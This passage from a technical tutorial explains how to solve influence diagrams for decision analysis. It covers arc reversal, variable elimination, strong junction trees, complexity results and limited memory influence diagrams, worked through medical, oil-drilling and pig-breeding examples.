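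When information has a price, buying it becomes a decision in the diagram. With Qi and Poole's figures, the wildcatter can expect 40 if he drills without testing. A free test would raise this to 44.3, since he would not drill if the report showed no seismic structure. The test costs 10, so he should not buy it.

The physician's 0.048 and 1.292 are amounts of utility, not money. She can compare them with each other, but comparing them with gains in other problems can mislead. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two equally risk-averse departments of one organisation. One can take or refuse an even bet of $1,000. The other chooses between a sure $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Each could pay to learn the outcome of its gamble in advance. If the organisation's risk tolerance, a dollar measure of its willingness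 to gamble, is $3,000, the information raises expected utility by 0.142 in the first department and 0.123 in the second. But the first should pay at most about $459 for it, while the second should pay up to $623. Gains in expected utility and maximum prices are sure to rank information in the same order across problems only if utility is linear in money.

The analyst cannot add an arrow that would close a cycle. In Shachter's example, a patient with suspected herpes encephalitis must decide whether to take a drug with serious side effects. She can ask what it would be worth to know whether she has the disease, because the treatment does not affect that. But her recovery depends on the treatment, so an arrow from recovery to the treatment decision would close a cycle, and the diagram as drawn cannot give the value of knowing in advance whether she will recover. To find that value, the analyst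 has to redraw the diagram with separate uncertain quantities for how she would fare under each option.

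## Solving a diagram by reversing arrows and removing nodes

Olmsted's 1983 thesis and Shachter's 1986 paper, *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, made it possible to solve an influence diagram without first converting it into a decision tree. Shachter's algorithm works on any well-formed diagram, meaning one that meets the four conditions of the classical form.

The algorithm removes nodes one at a time until only the utility node remains, with a single number in its table. Each step leaves an influence diagram with the same maximum expected utility, so this number is the maximum expected utility of the original diagram. Whenever the algorithm removes a decision node, it records the best policy for that decision.

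### The four operations

**Deleting a barren node.** A barren node is a chance or decision node with no children, and the solver can delete it at any time. The probabilities of a barren chance node X sum to 1 for any values a of its parents (Σ_x Pr(x | a) = 1), so the node drops out of the calculation. A barren decision has no effect on utility, so any option will do. In the physician's problem, the only arrow from S goes to the treatment decision, so S would be barren if she could not see the symptom before choosing.

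**Removing a chance node.** If the only child of X is the utility node U, the solver averages over X:

U_new(a, b) = Σ_x Pr(x | a) × U(x, b).

Here a stands for the values of X's parents and b for the values of U's other parents. The new table depends on a, so U inherits X's parents. This step corresponds to averaging out in a decision tree.

**Removing a decision node.** The solver can remove a decision T if its only child is U and every other parent of U is also a parent of T. It then maximises over the options t:

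U_new(b) = max_t U(t, b).

The optimal policy is to choose, for each b, the option that gives the maximum. This step corresponds to folding back, and it adds no parents to U. Any parent of T that is not a parent of U does not affect the choice and may become barren.

The condition on the other parents of U keeps the solution from relying on information the decision maker does not have. If the solver maximised over the physician's original utility table, which depends on D and P, it would pick the best treatment for each combination of the two and arrive at an expected utility of 9.42. A physician who could observe both D and P would achieve that, but this one sees only the symptom and can achieve at most 7.988.

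**Reversing an arrow.** Often the solver cannot remove a chance node X because it has an arrow to another chance node Y. It can then turn the arrow around with Bayes' rule. Let a be the values of the parents that only X has, b those of the parents the two nodes share, and c those of Y's parents other than X that X does not share. The new tables are

Pr(y | a, b, c) = Σ_x Pr(y | x, b, c) × Pr(x | a, b)

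Pr(x | y, a, b, c) = Pr(y | x, b, c) × Pr(x | a, b) / Pr(y | a, b, c).

The solver can do this only if the arrow is the only directed path from X to Y.

### Why reversal adds arrows, and when it is impossible

Both new tables depend on a, b and c, so each node inherits the other's parents. In Shachter's example of an HIV test, a person's risk behaviour affects whether she is infected, and the test result depends on her infection status and the type of test. Reversing the arrow from infection to result makes risk behaviour a parent of the result, because a positive result is more likely for someone at high risk. It also makes the type of test a parent of infection, because a positive result is stronger evidence of infection when the test is more accurate.

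Shachter (1989), in *Evidence Absorption and Propagation through Evidence Reversals*, proves that the inherited parents are enough. The product of the two old tables must equal the joint probability of X and Y given a, b and c, which requires that also knowing c doesn't change the probability of X. A variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, so this holds as long as none of Y's other parents is a descendant of X. If one were, there would be a second directed path from X through that parent to Y.

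Reversing an arrow would also create a cycle if a second directed path connected the same two nodes in the same direction. Suppose the disease caused the symptom directly as well as through the pathological state, so that the diagram had an arrow D → S alongside D → P → S. Reversing D → S would produce the loop S → D → P → S. The solver could avoid this by reversing D → P first, leaving D → S as the only directed path from D to S.

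### Why the procedure always finishes

In a well-formed diagram with one utility node, the solver can always apply at least one of the four operations until the diagram is solved.

Suppose the decision maker has not observed a chance node X by the time of the last decision. Then X has no arrow into any decision, because under no-forgetting she would still know its value at the last one. All its children are therefore chance nodes or U. In an ordering that places parents before children, let Y be the earliest chance child of X. A second directed path from X to Y would have to pass through another chance child of X that comes before Y, and there is none, so the solver can reverse the arrow from X to Y.

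Each reversal leaves X with one fewer child. Eventually X has only U as a child, or no children, and the solver can remove it.

Once the solver has removed all the unobserved chance nodes, the decision maker knows every remaining chance variable when she makes the last decision. That decision cannot have a chance node as a child because this would create a cycle, so its only possible child is U. She knows everything else that U depends on, including her earlier choices, so the solver can remove the decision. The decision before it is now the last, and the solver repeats the process. When no decisions are left, the solver removes the remaining chance nodes in the same way.

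This argument depends on no-forgetting. Without it, U could depend on an earlier choice the decision maker no longer remembers, and the solver could not maximise.

### The physician's problem, step by step

The physician observes S before choosing T and never observes D or P. The solver must therefore remove D and P before T, and T before S. Shenoy uses the order D, P, T, S. The results below come from unrounded probabilities.

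D has arrows to P and U, so the solver first reverses D → P. Neither node has other parents to pass on.

| | Joint probability | Probability of this value of P | Probability of this value of D given P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D and P | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.080 | 0.215 | 0.3721 |
| P without D | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 | 0.215 | 0.6279 |
| D without P | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 | 0.785 | 0.0255 |
| Neither | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 | 0.785 | 0.9745 |

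D now has only U as a child, so the solver averages over it. The new utility table depends on T and P:

| | P present | P absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 0.3721 × 10 + 0.6279 × 6 = 7.4884 | 0.0255 × 8 + 0.9745 × 4 = 4.1019 |
| Do not treat | 0.3721 × 0 + 0.6279 × 2 = 1.2558 | 0.0255 × 1 + 0.9745 × 10 = 9.7707 |

P still has an arrow to S, so the solver reverses that one too:

| | Joint probability | Probability of this value of S | Probability of this value of P given S |
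| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and S | 0.215 × 0.70 = 0.1505 | 0.3075 | 0.4894 |
| S without P | 0.785 × 0.20 = 0.1570 | 0.3075 | 0.5106 |
| P without S | 0.215 × 0.30 = 0.0645 | 0.6925 | 0.0931 |
| Neither | 0.785 × 0.80 = 0.6280 | 0.6925 | 0.9069 |

Removing P gives U a new parent, S:

| | Symptom | No symptom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 0.4894 × 7.4884 + 0.5106 × 4.1019 = 5.7593 | 0.0931 × 7.4884 + 0.9069 × 4.1019 = 4.4173 |
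| Do not treat | 0.4894 × 1.2558 + 0.5106 × 9.7707 = 5.6033 | 0.0931 × 1.2558 + 0.9069 × 9.7707 = 8.9776 |

U now depends only on T and S, and the physician knows S when she chooses. The solver can therefore remove T by taking the larger number in each column and recording the option it belongs to:

| | Symptom | No symptom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best option | treat | do not treat |
| Expected utility | 5.7593 | 8.9776 |

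Only S is left. Averaging over it gives 0.3075 × 5.7593 + 0.6925 × 8.9776 = 7.988, the value of the problem.

### Counting the arithmetic

The solver and the decision tree produce the same intermediate utilities. The difference is in how they get the probabilities. Shenoy counts every addition, multiplication, division and comparison:

| | Decision tree | Influence diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the probabilities | 30 | 20 |
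| Averaging and maximising | 29 | 29 |
| Total | 59 | 49 |

The decision tree takes 30 operations, starting with the joint probabilities of all eight combinations of D, P and S. Because S is independent of D given P, the solver can work with two variables at a time, at 10 operations per reversal, and remove D before S enters the calculation.

The saving grows with the length of the chain. Suppose 20 binary variables form a chain, the decision maker observes only the last, and utility depends only on her choice and the first variable. The solver needs 19 reversals, or 190 operations, to get the probabilities it uses, while the full joint table has more than a million entries.

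As in the tree, the order of D and P affects the amount of work. Removing P first means reversing P → S while D is still a parent of P, so S inherits D and the tables double in size. By the same count, this order takes 71 operations, more than the tree takes.

Even the better order involves unnecessary arithmetic. For treated patients who have both P and S, removing D in effect divides 0.080 × 10 + 0.135 × 6 = 1.61 by 0.215 to get 7.4884. The solver later multiplies by 0.215 again when it computes the joint probabilities of P and S. It also divides by 0.3075 and then multiplies by 0.3075 at the end. These operations cancel, and the patients contribute 1.61 × 0.70 = 1.127 to the final 7.988. Shenoy points out that the decision problem itself does not require the divisions. They arise because every chance node in an influence diagram must have a proper conditional distribution, even in the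 intermediate diagrams. Later methods drop that requirement.

### Several utility nodes

The original algorithm assumed a single utility node. In *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (1990), Tatman and Shachter extended it to utilities made up of separate parts. They introduced the "super value node", which combines the utility functions of its parents, for example by adding them. The solver needs one more operation, which merges two utility nodes that are added together:

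U_new(a, b) = U_1(a) + U_2(b).

It should put off merging for as long as possible, because the merged table depends on everything that either part depended on.

Hansen (2021) works through a simple version of the oil wildcatter's problem in *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams and finite-horizon partially observable decision processes*. The site is dry with probability 0.5, wet with 0.3 and soaking with 0.2. Drilling yields −70, 50 or 200, respectively. A seismic test costs 10 and gives one of three results. The cost of the test and the profit from drilling have separate utility nodes.

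The solver removes the oil node first, which makes the drilling profit depend on the test decision, the result and the drilling decision. With a test, the expected profit from drilling is 87.5 after a "closed" result, 32.9 after "open" and −30.5 after "diffuse". Without a test it is 20. So the wildcatter should drill unless the result is diffuse. Averaging over the results gives 32.5 with a test and 20 without. The solver finally subtracts the cost of the test, which leaves 22.5 with a test against 20 without, so he should test.

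Merging the utility nodes early would have done little harm here, but it is impractical in problems with many stages. In a Markov decision process, the decision maker sees the current state at each stage, acts and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose there are ten stages, with two states and two actions at each, and every reward depends only on the state and action at its own stage. A single utility node would need a table with 2^20 entries, or more than a million. If each reward has its own node, the solver removes the tenth action and then the tenth state, which leaves a table over the ninth state and action. It adds this table to the ninth reward and continues backward, so no utility table ever has more than four entries. This is dynamic programming, the standard way to solve such processes.

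### How tables grow

In other problems the tables grow whatever the solver does, because nodes keep inheriting parents. Suppose a disease has ten yes-or-no symptoms that are independent of one another given the disease, and a physician sees all ten before choosing a treatment. The diagram needs 21 probabilities. To remove the disease, the solver has to reverse ten arrows. The second symptom inherits the first as a parent, the third inherits the first two, and so on. After the ten reversals, the diagram needs 2,047 probabilities, as many as a joint distribution with no independence.

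Much of this growth comes from planning for every possible set of symptoms. If a patient's symptoms are already known, the physician needs only the probability of each observed symptom with and without the disease. Shachter calls the operation for this case "evidence reversal". It leaves no arrow between the disease and the symptom, because an observed variable has only one possible value. The physician would update the probability of the disease ten times, and no table would grow. Evidence reversal can still add arrows when an observed variable has several parents, because those parents may become dependent on one another.

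Known symptoms help only with observations already made. A decision maker planning several stages ahead must also allow for future observations, and under no-forgetting her later policies may depend on all of them. Hansen wrote in 2021 that the best algorithms for influence diagrams could handle no more than a few decisions.

### Keeping the hidden variables until last

*A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation* (Hansen, Shi and Khaled, 2016) borrows a method from partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the decision maker gets only imperfect observations of the state. Influence diagram algorithms usually find the best action for each history of observations and actions, while POMDP algorithms find it for each belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states. Many histories can lead to the same belief, or to beliefs that call for the same action.

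The 2016 algorithm keeps the operations for chance nodes the decision maker never observes, but replaces those for decisions and observations. The solver can remove a decision or an observation while the hidden variables are still in the diagram. It stores a list of strategies for the rest of the problem, with each one's expected utility in every hidden state, instead of choosing an option for each history.

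The physician's problem shows how this works. Once the solver has removed D, the only hidden variable is P, and it can remove S next. There are four ways to respond to the symptom:

| Strategy | Expected utility if P is present | Expected utility if P is absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always treat | 7.49 | 4.10 |
| Treat if and only if the symptom is present | 5.62 | 8.64 |
| Never treat | 1.26 | 9.77 |
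| Treat if and only if the symptom is absent | 3.13 | 5.24 |

The last strategy is worse than the second in both columns, so the solver discards it. Each of the other three is best for some probability of P. If the probability of D given P stays fixed, the physician should never treat when the probability of P is below about 0.206, always treat when it is above about 0.708, and follow the symptom in between. The actual probability is 0.215, so the best policy is again to follow the symptom, with a value of 7.988. Observing the symptom was worth so little because 0.215 is close to the lower threshold.

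In larger problems, a strategy may not be best for any belief even if no single alternative beats it in every column. Hansen and colleagues use linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, to find strategies that are never best.

The new algorithm was tested on a robot that starts at a random place in a maze and has ten moves to reach a goal. The robot's sensors detect only the walls next to it. Each stage has 16 possible observations and 4 actions, which makes 64^10 histories, more than 10^18, so methods that list histories cannot solve the problem. The new algorithm solved it in less than a minute, and the optimal strategy fitted in a graph with 123 action nodes.

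The results were different for the problem of a farmer who chooses a fungicide after checking the crop and the mildew once each. This problem has only 64 histories but 4^16 possible strategies, over four billion. The solver took a fraction of a second when it removed the hidden variables first, as Shachter's algorithm does, but had not finished after 30 minutes when it left them until last. The new algorithm can use either order, so it need not be slower than the old one, but it relies on rules of thumb to choose the order.

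## Solving a diagram by variable elimination and junction trees

Olmsted and Shachter developed arc reversal to solve influence diagrams. In the same years, researchers in artificial intelligence were writing programs that take a set of observations in a Bayesian network and update the probabilities of everything else in it. Gregory Cooper, of Stanford's medical computing group, showed that any such program can also solve a decision problem.

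### Decisions as questions about probability

Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, makes two changes to the diagram. Each decision node becomes a chance node. Its options can have any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because the method always fixes the decision before it asks a question. The utility node becomes a chance node V that is either true or false, with

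Pr(V = true | a) = (U(a) − U_min) / (U_max − U_min).

Here a stands for the values of the utility node's parents, and U_min and U_max are the lowest and highest utilities in the table. This only shifts and rescales the utilities, so the ranking of the options stays the same. The expected utility of option d given evidence e is

EU(d | e) = (U_max − U_min) × Pr(V = true | d, e) + U_min.

The physician's utilities run from 0 to 10, so the conversion just divides them by 10. Her problem becomes four questions for the network program, one for each combination of symptom and treatment:

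| Probability that V is true | Treat | Do not treat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| No symptom | 0.442 | 0.898 |

If she has already seen the symptom, two questions are enough. Cooper had this case in mind, because a medical expert system usually has some facts about the patient before it makes a recommendation.

With several decisions, the method solves the last one first. For each possible history of observations and choices, the program finds the best final option. It then averages over what the decision maker might observe just before that decision, which gives the value of each option at the previous decision. Cooper notes that this amounts to building a decision tree while solving it. The method avoids storing large tables, but the number of questions grows with the number of histories. Ten rounds of one yes-or-no observation and one yes-or-no choice would take 2^20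 questions, more than a million.

Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, need only one question per decision. They give all the options of a decision equal probability, enter U = 1 as if someone had observed the best possible outcome, and ask for the joint distribution of the decision and the information behind it. For each state of that information, the most probable option is the best one. Picking the most probable choice given a good outcome looks odd, but it follows from Bayes' rule:

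Pr(d | U = 1, r) = Pr(U = 1 | d, r) × Pr(d | r) / Pr(U = 1 | r).

Here r is the information available at the decision. Only the first term on the right-hand side, the rescaled expected utility, differs between options. For the physician, the probability of "treat" is 0.507 given the symptom and U = 1, and 0.330 given no symptom and U = 1, so she should treat only if the patient has the symptom. Unlike Cooper's version, this method requires the options to start with equal probabilities. If "treat" started at 0.4, the program would wrongly recommend against treating patients with the symptom. After finding the best policy for the last decision, the program enters it as that decision's distribution and moves to the decision before.

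### Elimination with tables that need not sum to one

Prakash Shenoy dropped the conversion to probabilities. His method, published in *A Fusion Algorithm for Solving Bayesian Decision Problems* (1991) and *Valuation-Based Systems for Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1992), works on a collection of tables, which he calls valuations and most later writers call potentials. A potential gives a number for each combination of values of some variables. The numbers need not sum to one or be conditional probabilities.

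To remove a variable, the solver multiplies together all the tables that mention it. It then sums over the variable's values if it is a chance variable, or takes the maximum if it is a decision, and replaces the multiplied tables with the result.

The physician's problem starts with four tables: Pr(D), Pr(P | D), Pr(S | P) and the utilities. All except Pr(S | P) mention D. Multiplying those three and summing out D gives:

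| | P present | P absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 0.080 × 10 + 0.135 × 6 = 1.61 | 0.020 × 8 + 0.765 × 4 = 3.22 |
| Do not treat | 0.080 × 0 + 0.135 × 2 = 0.27 | 0.020 × 1 + 0.765 × 10 = 7.67 |

These numbers are utilities weighted by probability. For instance, treated patients with the pathological state contribute 1.61 to the average over all patients. The top row sums to 4.83, the expected utility of always treating, and the bottom row sums to 7.94, the expected utility of never treating.

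The solver next multiplies this table by Pr(S | P) and sums out P:

| | Symptom | No symptom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 0.70 × 1.61 + 0.20 × 3.22 = 1.771 | 0.30 × 1.61 + 0.80 × 3.22 = 3.059 |
| Do not treat | 0.70 × 0.27 + 0.20 × 7.67 = 1.723 | 0.30 × 0.27 + 0.80 × 7.67 = 6.217 |

Maximising over the treatment gives 1.771 for patients with the symptom, whom the doctor treats, and 6.217 for the rest, whom she does not, for a total of 7.988. Using Shenoy's way of counting operations, these steps take 31, none of them divisions, compared with 49 for arc reversal and 59 for the decision tree.

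Shachter and Peot regard Shenoy's method and their own as only incremental changes to arc reversal. They note that Pierre Ndilikilikesha's modified version of arc reversal, which also stops normalising the probabilities, gets the same savings directly on the influence diagram. Other researchers who built on Shenoy's work agree that Ndilikilikesha's method and Shenoy's are equally efficient. The saving therefore comes from no longer maintaining conditional distributions, which a solver can do with or without the diagram.

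Shachter and Peot also question the broader argument for valuations, that they work for other ways of representing uncertainty as well as probability. They argue that decision making is well defined only in the Bayesian case. *A Decision Calculus for Belief Functions in Valuation-Based Systems* (1992) attempts to define it outside that case by applying Shenoy's algorithm to belief functions, which can give weight to a set of possibilities without dividing that weight among its members.

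Division comes back when the utility is a sum of several tables. Suppose that treatment also cost the physician one unit of utility, recorded in a separate table. After summing out D, the solver could not subtract 1 from 1.61, because 1.61 includes the probability of P and the cost does not. It could divide 1.61 by 0.215, the probability of P, which gives the familiar 7.4884, and subtract the cost from that. It would then have to keep the probability table for later. In general, removing a chance variable X gives one new probability table and one new utility table:

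φ_new = Σ_x φ

ψ_new = (Σ_x φ × ψ) / φ_new

Here φ is the product of the probability tables that mention X, and ψ is the sum of the utility tables that mention X. The solver could avoid the division by first adding all the utility tables together, but that might create one very large table.

### Why the order is fixed

The solver had to remove D and P before the treatment decision, and the treatment decision before S. Other orders also produce a number, but each is the answer to a different problem:

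| Order of operations | What the physician knows when she chooses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum over D, P and S, then maximise over T | nothing | 7.940 |
| Sum over D and P, maximise over T, sum over S | the symptom | 7.988 |
| Sum over D and S, maximise over T, sum over P | the pathological state | 9.280 |
| Sum over S, maximise over T, sum over D and P | the disease and the pathological state | 9.420 |

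If the solver sums out a variable after maximising over a decision, the decision maker already knows that variable's value when she chooses. The solver can swap two neighbouring sums or two neighbouring maximisations, but generally not a sum and a maximisation.

For a diagram with decisions D_1, …, D_n, let I_0 be the chance variables that the decision maker observes before D_1, let I_k be those she observes between D_k and D_{k+1}, and let I_n be those she never observes or observes after the last decision. The value of the problem is

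MEU = Σ_{I_0} max_{D_1} Σ_{I_1} … max_{D_n} Σ_{I_n} Π Pr(x_i | parents of X_i) × Σ U_k,

and the solver works from the inside out. It can choose the order only within each group I_k.

This restriction can make the tables much larger. In the earlier example of a disease with ten yes-or-no symptoms, a program that only computes probabilities can remove the symptoms one at a time and never needs a table with more than two variables. If a physician will see all ten symptoms before choosing a treatment, the solver has to keep them until it has removed the treatment decision, so it must remove the disease first. Every symptom table and the utility table include the disease, so multiplying them produces a table over twelve variables with 4,096 entries.

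Some of the information may be useless, and the solver can detect this from the graph before doing any arithmetic. If the physician sees both the pathological state and the symptom, the pathological state d-separates the symptom from her utility. The solver can delete the arrow from the symptom to the treatment and then the symptom itself, which is now barren. *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks* (Zhang, 1994) gives an algorithm that removes every arc and node the graph shows to be unnecessary. Zhang's solution method then handles one decision and one portion of the network at a time. It can run on top of any Bayesian network program, uses no arc reversals and needs few divisions.

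### Strong junction trees

Variable elimination creates a series of tables, which the solver can plan in advance. In ordinary probability calculations the plan is a junction tree, a tree of clusters of variables. If two clusters share a variable, every cluster on the path between them contains it too. The solver does part of the calculation at each cluster and passes the result to a neighbouring cluster as a smaller table over the variables the two clusters share.

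*From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer, 1994) adapted this structure to decisions. The resulting strong junction tree has a cluster called the strong root, and all the calculation flows towards it. When a cluster passes a table towards the root, it removes the variables that the next cluster doesn't contain. The order of sums and maximisations must allow these variables to be removed before any that the two clusters share.

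They build the tree in these steps:

1. Drop the information arcs, then link every two variables that are parents of the same node, including a utility node. Then drop the utility nodes and the direction of the remaining arrows.
2. Remove the variables in a permitted order. Each time, link all the remaining neighbours of the removed variable to one another.
3. Take the largest fully linked groups of variables as clusters and connect them into a tree, starting from the root.

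The physician's tree has two clusters, {D, P, T} and the root, {P, S, T}. The first cluster sums out D and passes the root the probability of P and the same four utilities that arc reversal gives at that point. This step uses four divisions, the only ones in the calculation, whereas arc reversal uses eight. The root then sums out P, maximises over T and sums over S.

Updating probabilities for every variable requires an inward pass to the root of the junction tree and an outward pass back. Finding the best strategy requires only the inward pass, and the solver can read each policy from the cluster nearest the root that contains the decision. Shachter and Peot had already proved that a single pass is enough if the tree is arranged suitably.

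The main example of Jensen and colleagues has twelve chance variables, four decisions and four utility tables. With two values per variable, a table over all sixteen variables would have 65,536 entries, but the largest cluster in the junction tree has five variables and therefore 32 entries. Before the second decision, the decision maker knows three chance variables and her first choice, but the tree links that decision to only one of these four, a chance variable. Another of the chance variables matters only at the third decision.

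### How hard the problem is

Cooper, and later Shachter and Peot, describe solving influence diagrams as NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP. That class includes many problems with no known fast general method.

Solving an influence diagram is NP-hard, which can be shown with a bet on a logical formula. Fair coins decide whether each variable in the formula is true, and a chain of small tables works out whether the whole formula is true. The decision maker can decline the bet, or accept it and receive 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. The value of this problem is above zero exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true. A fast solver for influence diagrams could therefore determine whether such a combination exists, which is the standard example of a hard problem in NP. The diagram has only one decision, so no-forgetting holds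 automatically and doesn't make the problem easier.

NP-hardness is only a lower bound on the difficulty of solving a diagram, because with several decisions the solution itself can be very large. In the earlier ten-round problem, the last policy needs 524,288 entries.

The structure of the graph is a more useful guide. *Improvements to variable elimination and symbolic probabilistic inference for evaluating influence diagrams* (Cabañas, Cano and colleagues, 2016) gives the complexity of variable elimination as proportional to n × exp(w), where n is the number of variables and w is the treewidth. Treewidth measures how densely connected the graph is, and equals one less than the number of variables in the largest cluster under the best elimination order. In an influence diagram, the order must respect what the decision maker knows at each decision, so the relevant width can be much larger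 than for the same graph without decisions. Finding the best order is NP-hard too, so programs rely on rules of thumb, such as next removing the variable that creates the smallest table.

### Measured times

Cabañas and colleagues compared two exact methods on 18 influence diagrams from the literature. Two are real medical models, for non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL) and jaundice. The others include the oil wildcatter, the used car buyer, a poker hand and a robot maze.

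One method was variable elimination with a better order for multiplying tables. The other, symbolic probabilistic inference (SPI), chooses which two tables to combine next instead of which variable to remove, so it can combine two small tables that share no variable, which variable elimination never does. On a small example made up to show the effect, this cut the arithmetic from 366 operations to 282 by the paper's count.

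They solved each diagram 100 times with each method. The average times were:

| Diagram | Chance nodes | Decisions | Variable elimination | SPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHL | 17 | 3 | 10.31 s | 6.24 s |
| Maze | 14 | 2 | 3.52 s | 8.26 s |
| Jaundice | 21 | 2 | 1.23 s | 1.64 s |
| Other fifteen together | | | 0.27 s | 0.28 s |

SPI was faster on 10 of the 18 diagrams, but variable elimination took less time in total, 15.3 seconds against 16.4. When the same two methods did the calculations inside a strong junction tree, SPI was faster on 16 of the 18. Neither method is clearly better in general, and most of the test problems are too small for the difference to matter.

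The number of arithmetic operations predicted the faster method in 16 of the 18 cases. A program can count the operations without carrying them out, by tracking only which variables each table would contain. Counting took 75 milliseconds for the NHL diagram, so it would be worth doing before a calculation that takes several seconds.

The size of the largest cluster explains these times better than the number of decisions. One test diagram has nine decisions, but its largest cluster has only six variables, and both methods solved it in about 0.04 seconds. The NHL diagram has three decisions and a cluster of twelve variables with about 553,000 entries.

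Other researchers are more pessimistic about junction trees. *Influence diagrams for the optimization of a vehicle speed profile* (2015), which uses a strong junction tree in an engineering problem, describes the method as typically infeasible for large diagrams. *Solving Multistage Influence Diagrams using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2012) describes it as typically infeasible for all but very small ones, because the fixed order makes a strong junction tree need even more memory than an ordinary one. The NHL result suggests that the second assessment is somewhat too pessimistic, at least for problems with few decisions. But for problems in which information accumulates, Hansen gave a similar assessment in 2021, that the best algorithms could handle no more than a few decisions.

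### Bounds and approximations

A solver can sometimes find the best option without computing the exact value of each one. Cooper suggests using approximate network algorithms that give lower and upper bounds on a probability and tighten them as they run. The program can stop once the lower bound for one option is above the upper bounds for all the others.

How long that takes depends on how close the options are. For a patient without the symptom, the two probabilities are 0.442 and 0.898, so rough bounds are enough. For a patient with it, they are 0.576 and 0.560, so the bounds must be very tight. Simulation, which Cooper also considers, has the same problem. Making the difference twice its standard error would take about seven simulated patients per option in the first case and about 8,000 in the second. Cooper adds that simulation converges slowly when the observations are numerous or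 improbable.

Another way to get an upper bound is to maximise earlier than the decision maker's information allows, which gives the value for someone better informed. In the problem with ten symptoms, the solver could assume that the physician knows the disease. The symptoms would then drop out, and no table would have more than two variables. The value of any strategy is a lower bound. In the original problem with one symptom, never treating gives 7.94 and knowing the pathological state gives 9.28, so the true value must lie between them.

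Branch-and-bound search uses such bounds to avoid exploring most of the decision tree. It works through the possible histories and, at each choice, records the value of the best option so far. If the upper bound for another option is no higher than that value, the search skips everything below that option. The method needs far less memory than a junction tree because it can store one path at a time, but its speed depends on how tight the bounds are.

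## Limited memory influence diagrams

The methods described so far assume no-forgetting, which means that whoever makes the last decision knows every earlier observation and choice. A limited memory influence diagram (LIMID) drops that assumption. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) introduced the name and a method for improving strategies step by step. Zhang, Qi and Poole had already studied nearly the same diagrams under the name "decision networks".

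### Why no-forgetting fails

Teams often break the no-forgetting assumption. If several people work towards one goal but cannot easily communicate, one may decide on Tuesday without knowing what a colleague saw on Monday. Zhang adds that their decisions may have no fixed order, so the diagram can also lack the directed path through all decisions that the classical form requires.

A single decision maker may also keep no records. Lauritzen and Nilsson's example is a pig breeder who raises pigs for four months and then sells them. A healthy pig sells for 1,000 Danish kroner and a diseased one for 300. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig and can inject a drug for 100 kroner. One pig in ten has the disease in the first month, and after that the probabilities are:

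| | Healthy this month | Ill this month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test is positive | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Ill next month, without an injection | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Ill next month, with an injection | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If the breeder keeps records, his third choice can depend on three test results and two earlier injections, so its policy has 32 rows. The policy for a twelfth choice would have more than eight million rows. If he knows only the pig's age and the current test result, every policy has two rows, no matter how many choices he makes.

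Pruning also produces diagrams that violate no-forgetting. When a solver deletes information arcs because the observations are useless, later decisions no longer have all the parents of earlier decisions.

### What changes in the diagram

A LIMID has the same nodes, tables and expected utility formula as an ordinary influence diagram. In a LIMID, however, the parents of a decision are exactly the variables the decision maker knows and takes into account, so a missing information arc always means that the information is unavailable for that decision. The order of two decisions is fixed only if a directed path connects them.

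The breeder with records has 2^42 possible strategies, over four trillion, because his three policies have 2, 8 and 32 rows. The breeder without records has 64, because he has four possible policies for each month: never inject, always inject, inject if the test is positive, or inject if it is negative.

Folding back no longer works in general. To choose the best action in the third month, the forgetful breeder needs the probability that a pig with a given test result is ill, and this probability depends on how he treated pigs in the first two months. But the best treatment in those months depends on what he will do in the third.

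### Improving one policy at a time

Lauritzen and Nilsson's method, single policy updating, avoids this circle by changing one policy while holding the others fixed:

1. Start with any strategy. Choosing every option with equal probability usually works well.
2. Retract the policy for one decision.
3. For each state of that decision's parents, calculate how much each option would contribute to expected utility under the other policies.
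4. Make the option with the largest contribution the new policy for that state.
5. Go on to the next decision, and stop when a full cycle brings no improvement.

Step 3 uses a junction tree. The solver passes tables from the clusters towards one that contains the decision and its parents. When it turns to the next decision, it only needs to compute new messages between the old destination cluster and the new one. Since the other policies are fixed, the order of maximisations doesn't constrain the tree, and the solver can build it in whatever way needs the least computation. In the forgetful breeder's problem, no cluster has more than three variables, however many months there are, whereas with full records one cluster has to hold every test and every injection.

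Suppose the breeder begins by injecting at random, with probability one half each month. His expected utility is 644 kroner. The solver updates the third month first. Under random treatment, 26.3% of pigs are ill by then, and the contributions are as follows, leaving out the cost of earlier injections, which the third choice cannot change:

| | Positive test | Negative test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inject | 176.8 | 579.6 |
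| Do not inject | 141.2 | 590.1 |

The best policy is to inject if the test is positive. In the third month, an injection is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is above 1/7. That probability is 0.74 after a positive test and 0.07 after a negative one.

In the second month an injection is less valuable, because the pig can still fall ill or recover before the sale. A pig that is healthy at the start of the third month is worth 857 kroner under the new policy, and an ill one 514. The injection raises an ill pig's chance of being healthy by 0.4 and a healthy pig's by 0.1, so it covers its cost of 100 kroner only if the probability of disease is above 0.64. A positive test raises that probability to 0.67, just above this threshold. In the first month, an injection would add only 82 kroner to the value of even a pig known to be ill.

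| Month updated | New policy | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | inject at random | 644 |
| Third | inject if the test is positive | 667 |
| Second | inject if the test is positive | 690 |
| First | never inject | 727 |

A second cycle changes nothing. Lauritzen and Nilsson checked the 64 strategies and found none better. Never injecting gives 669 and always injecting gives 586.

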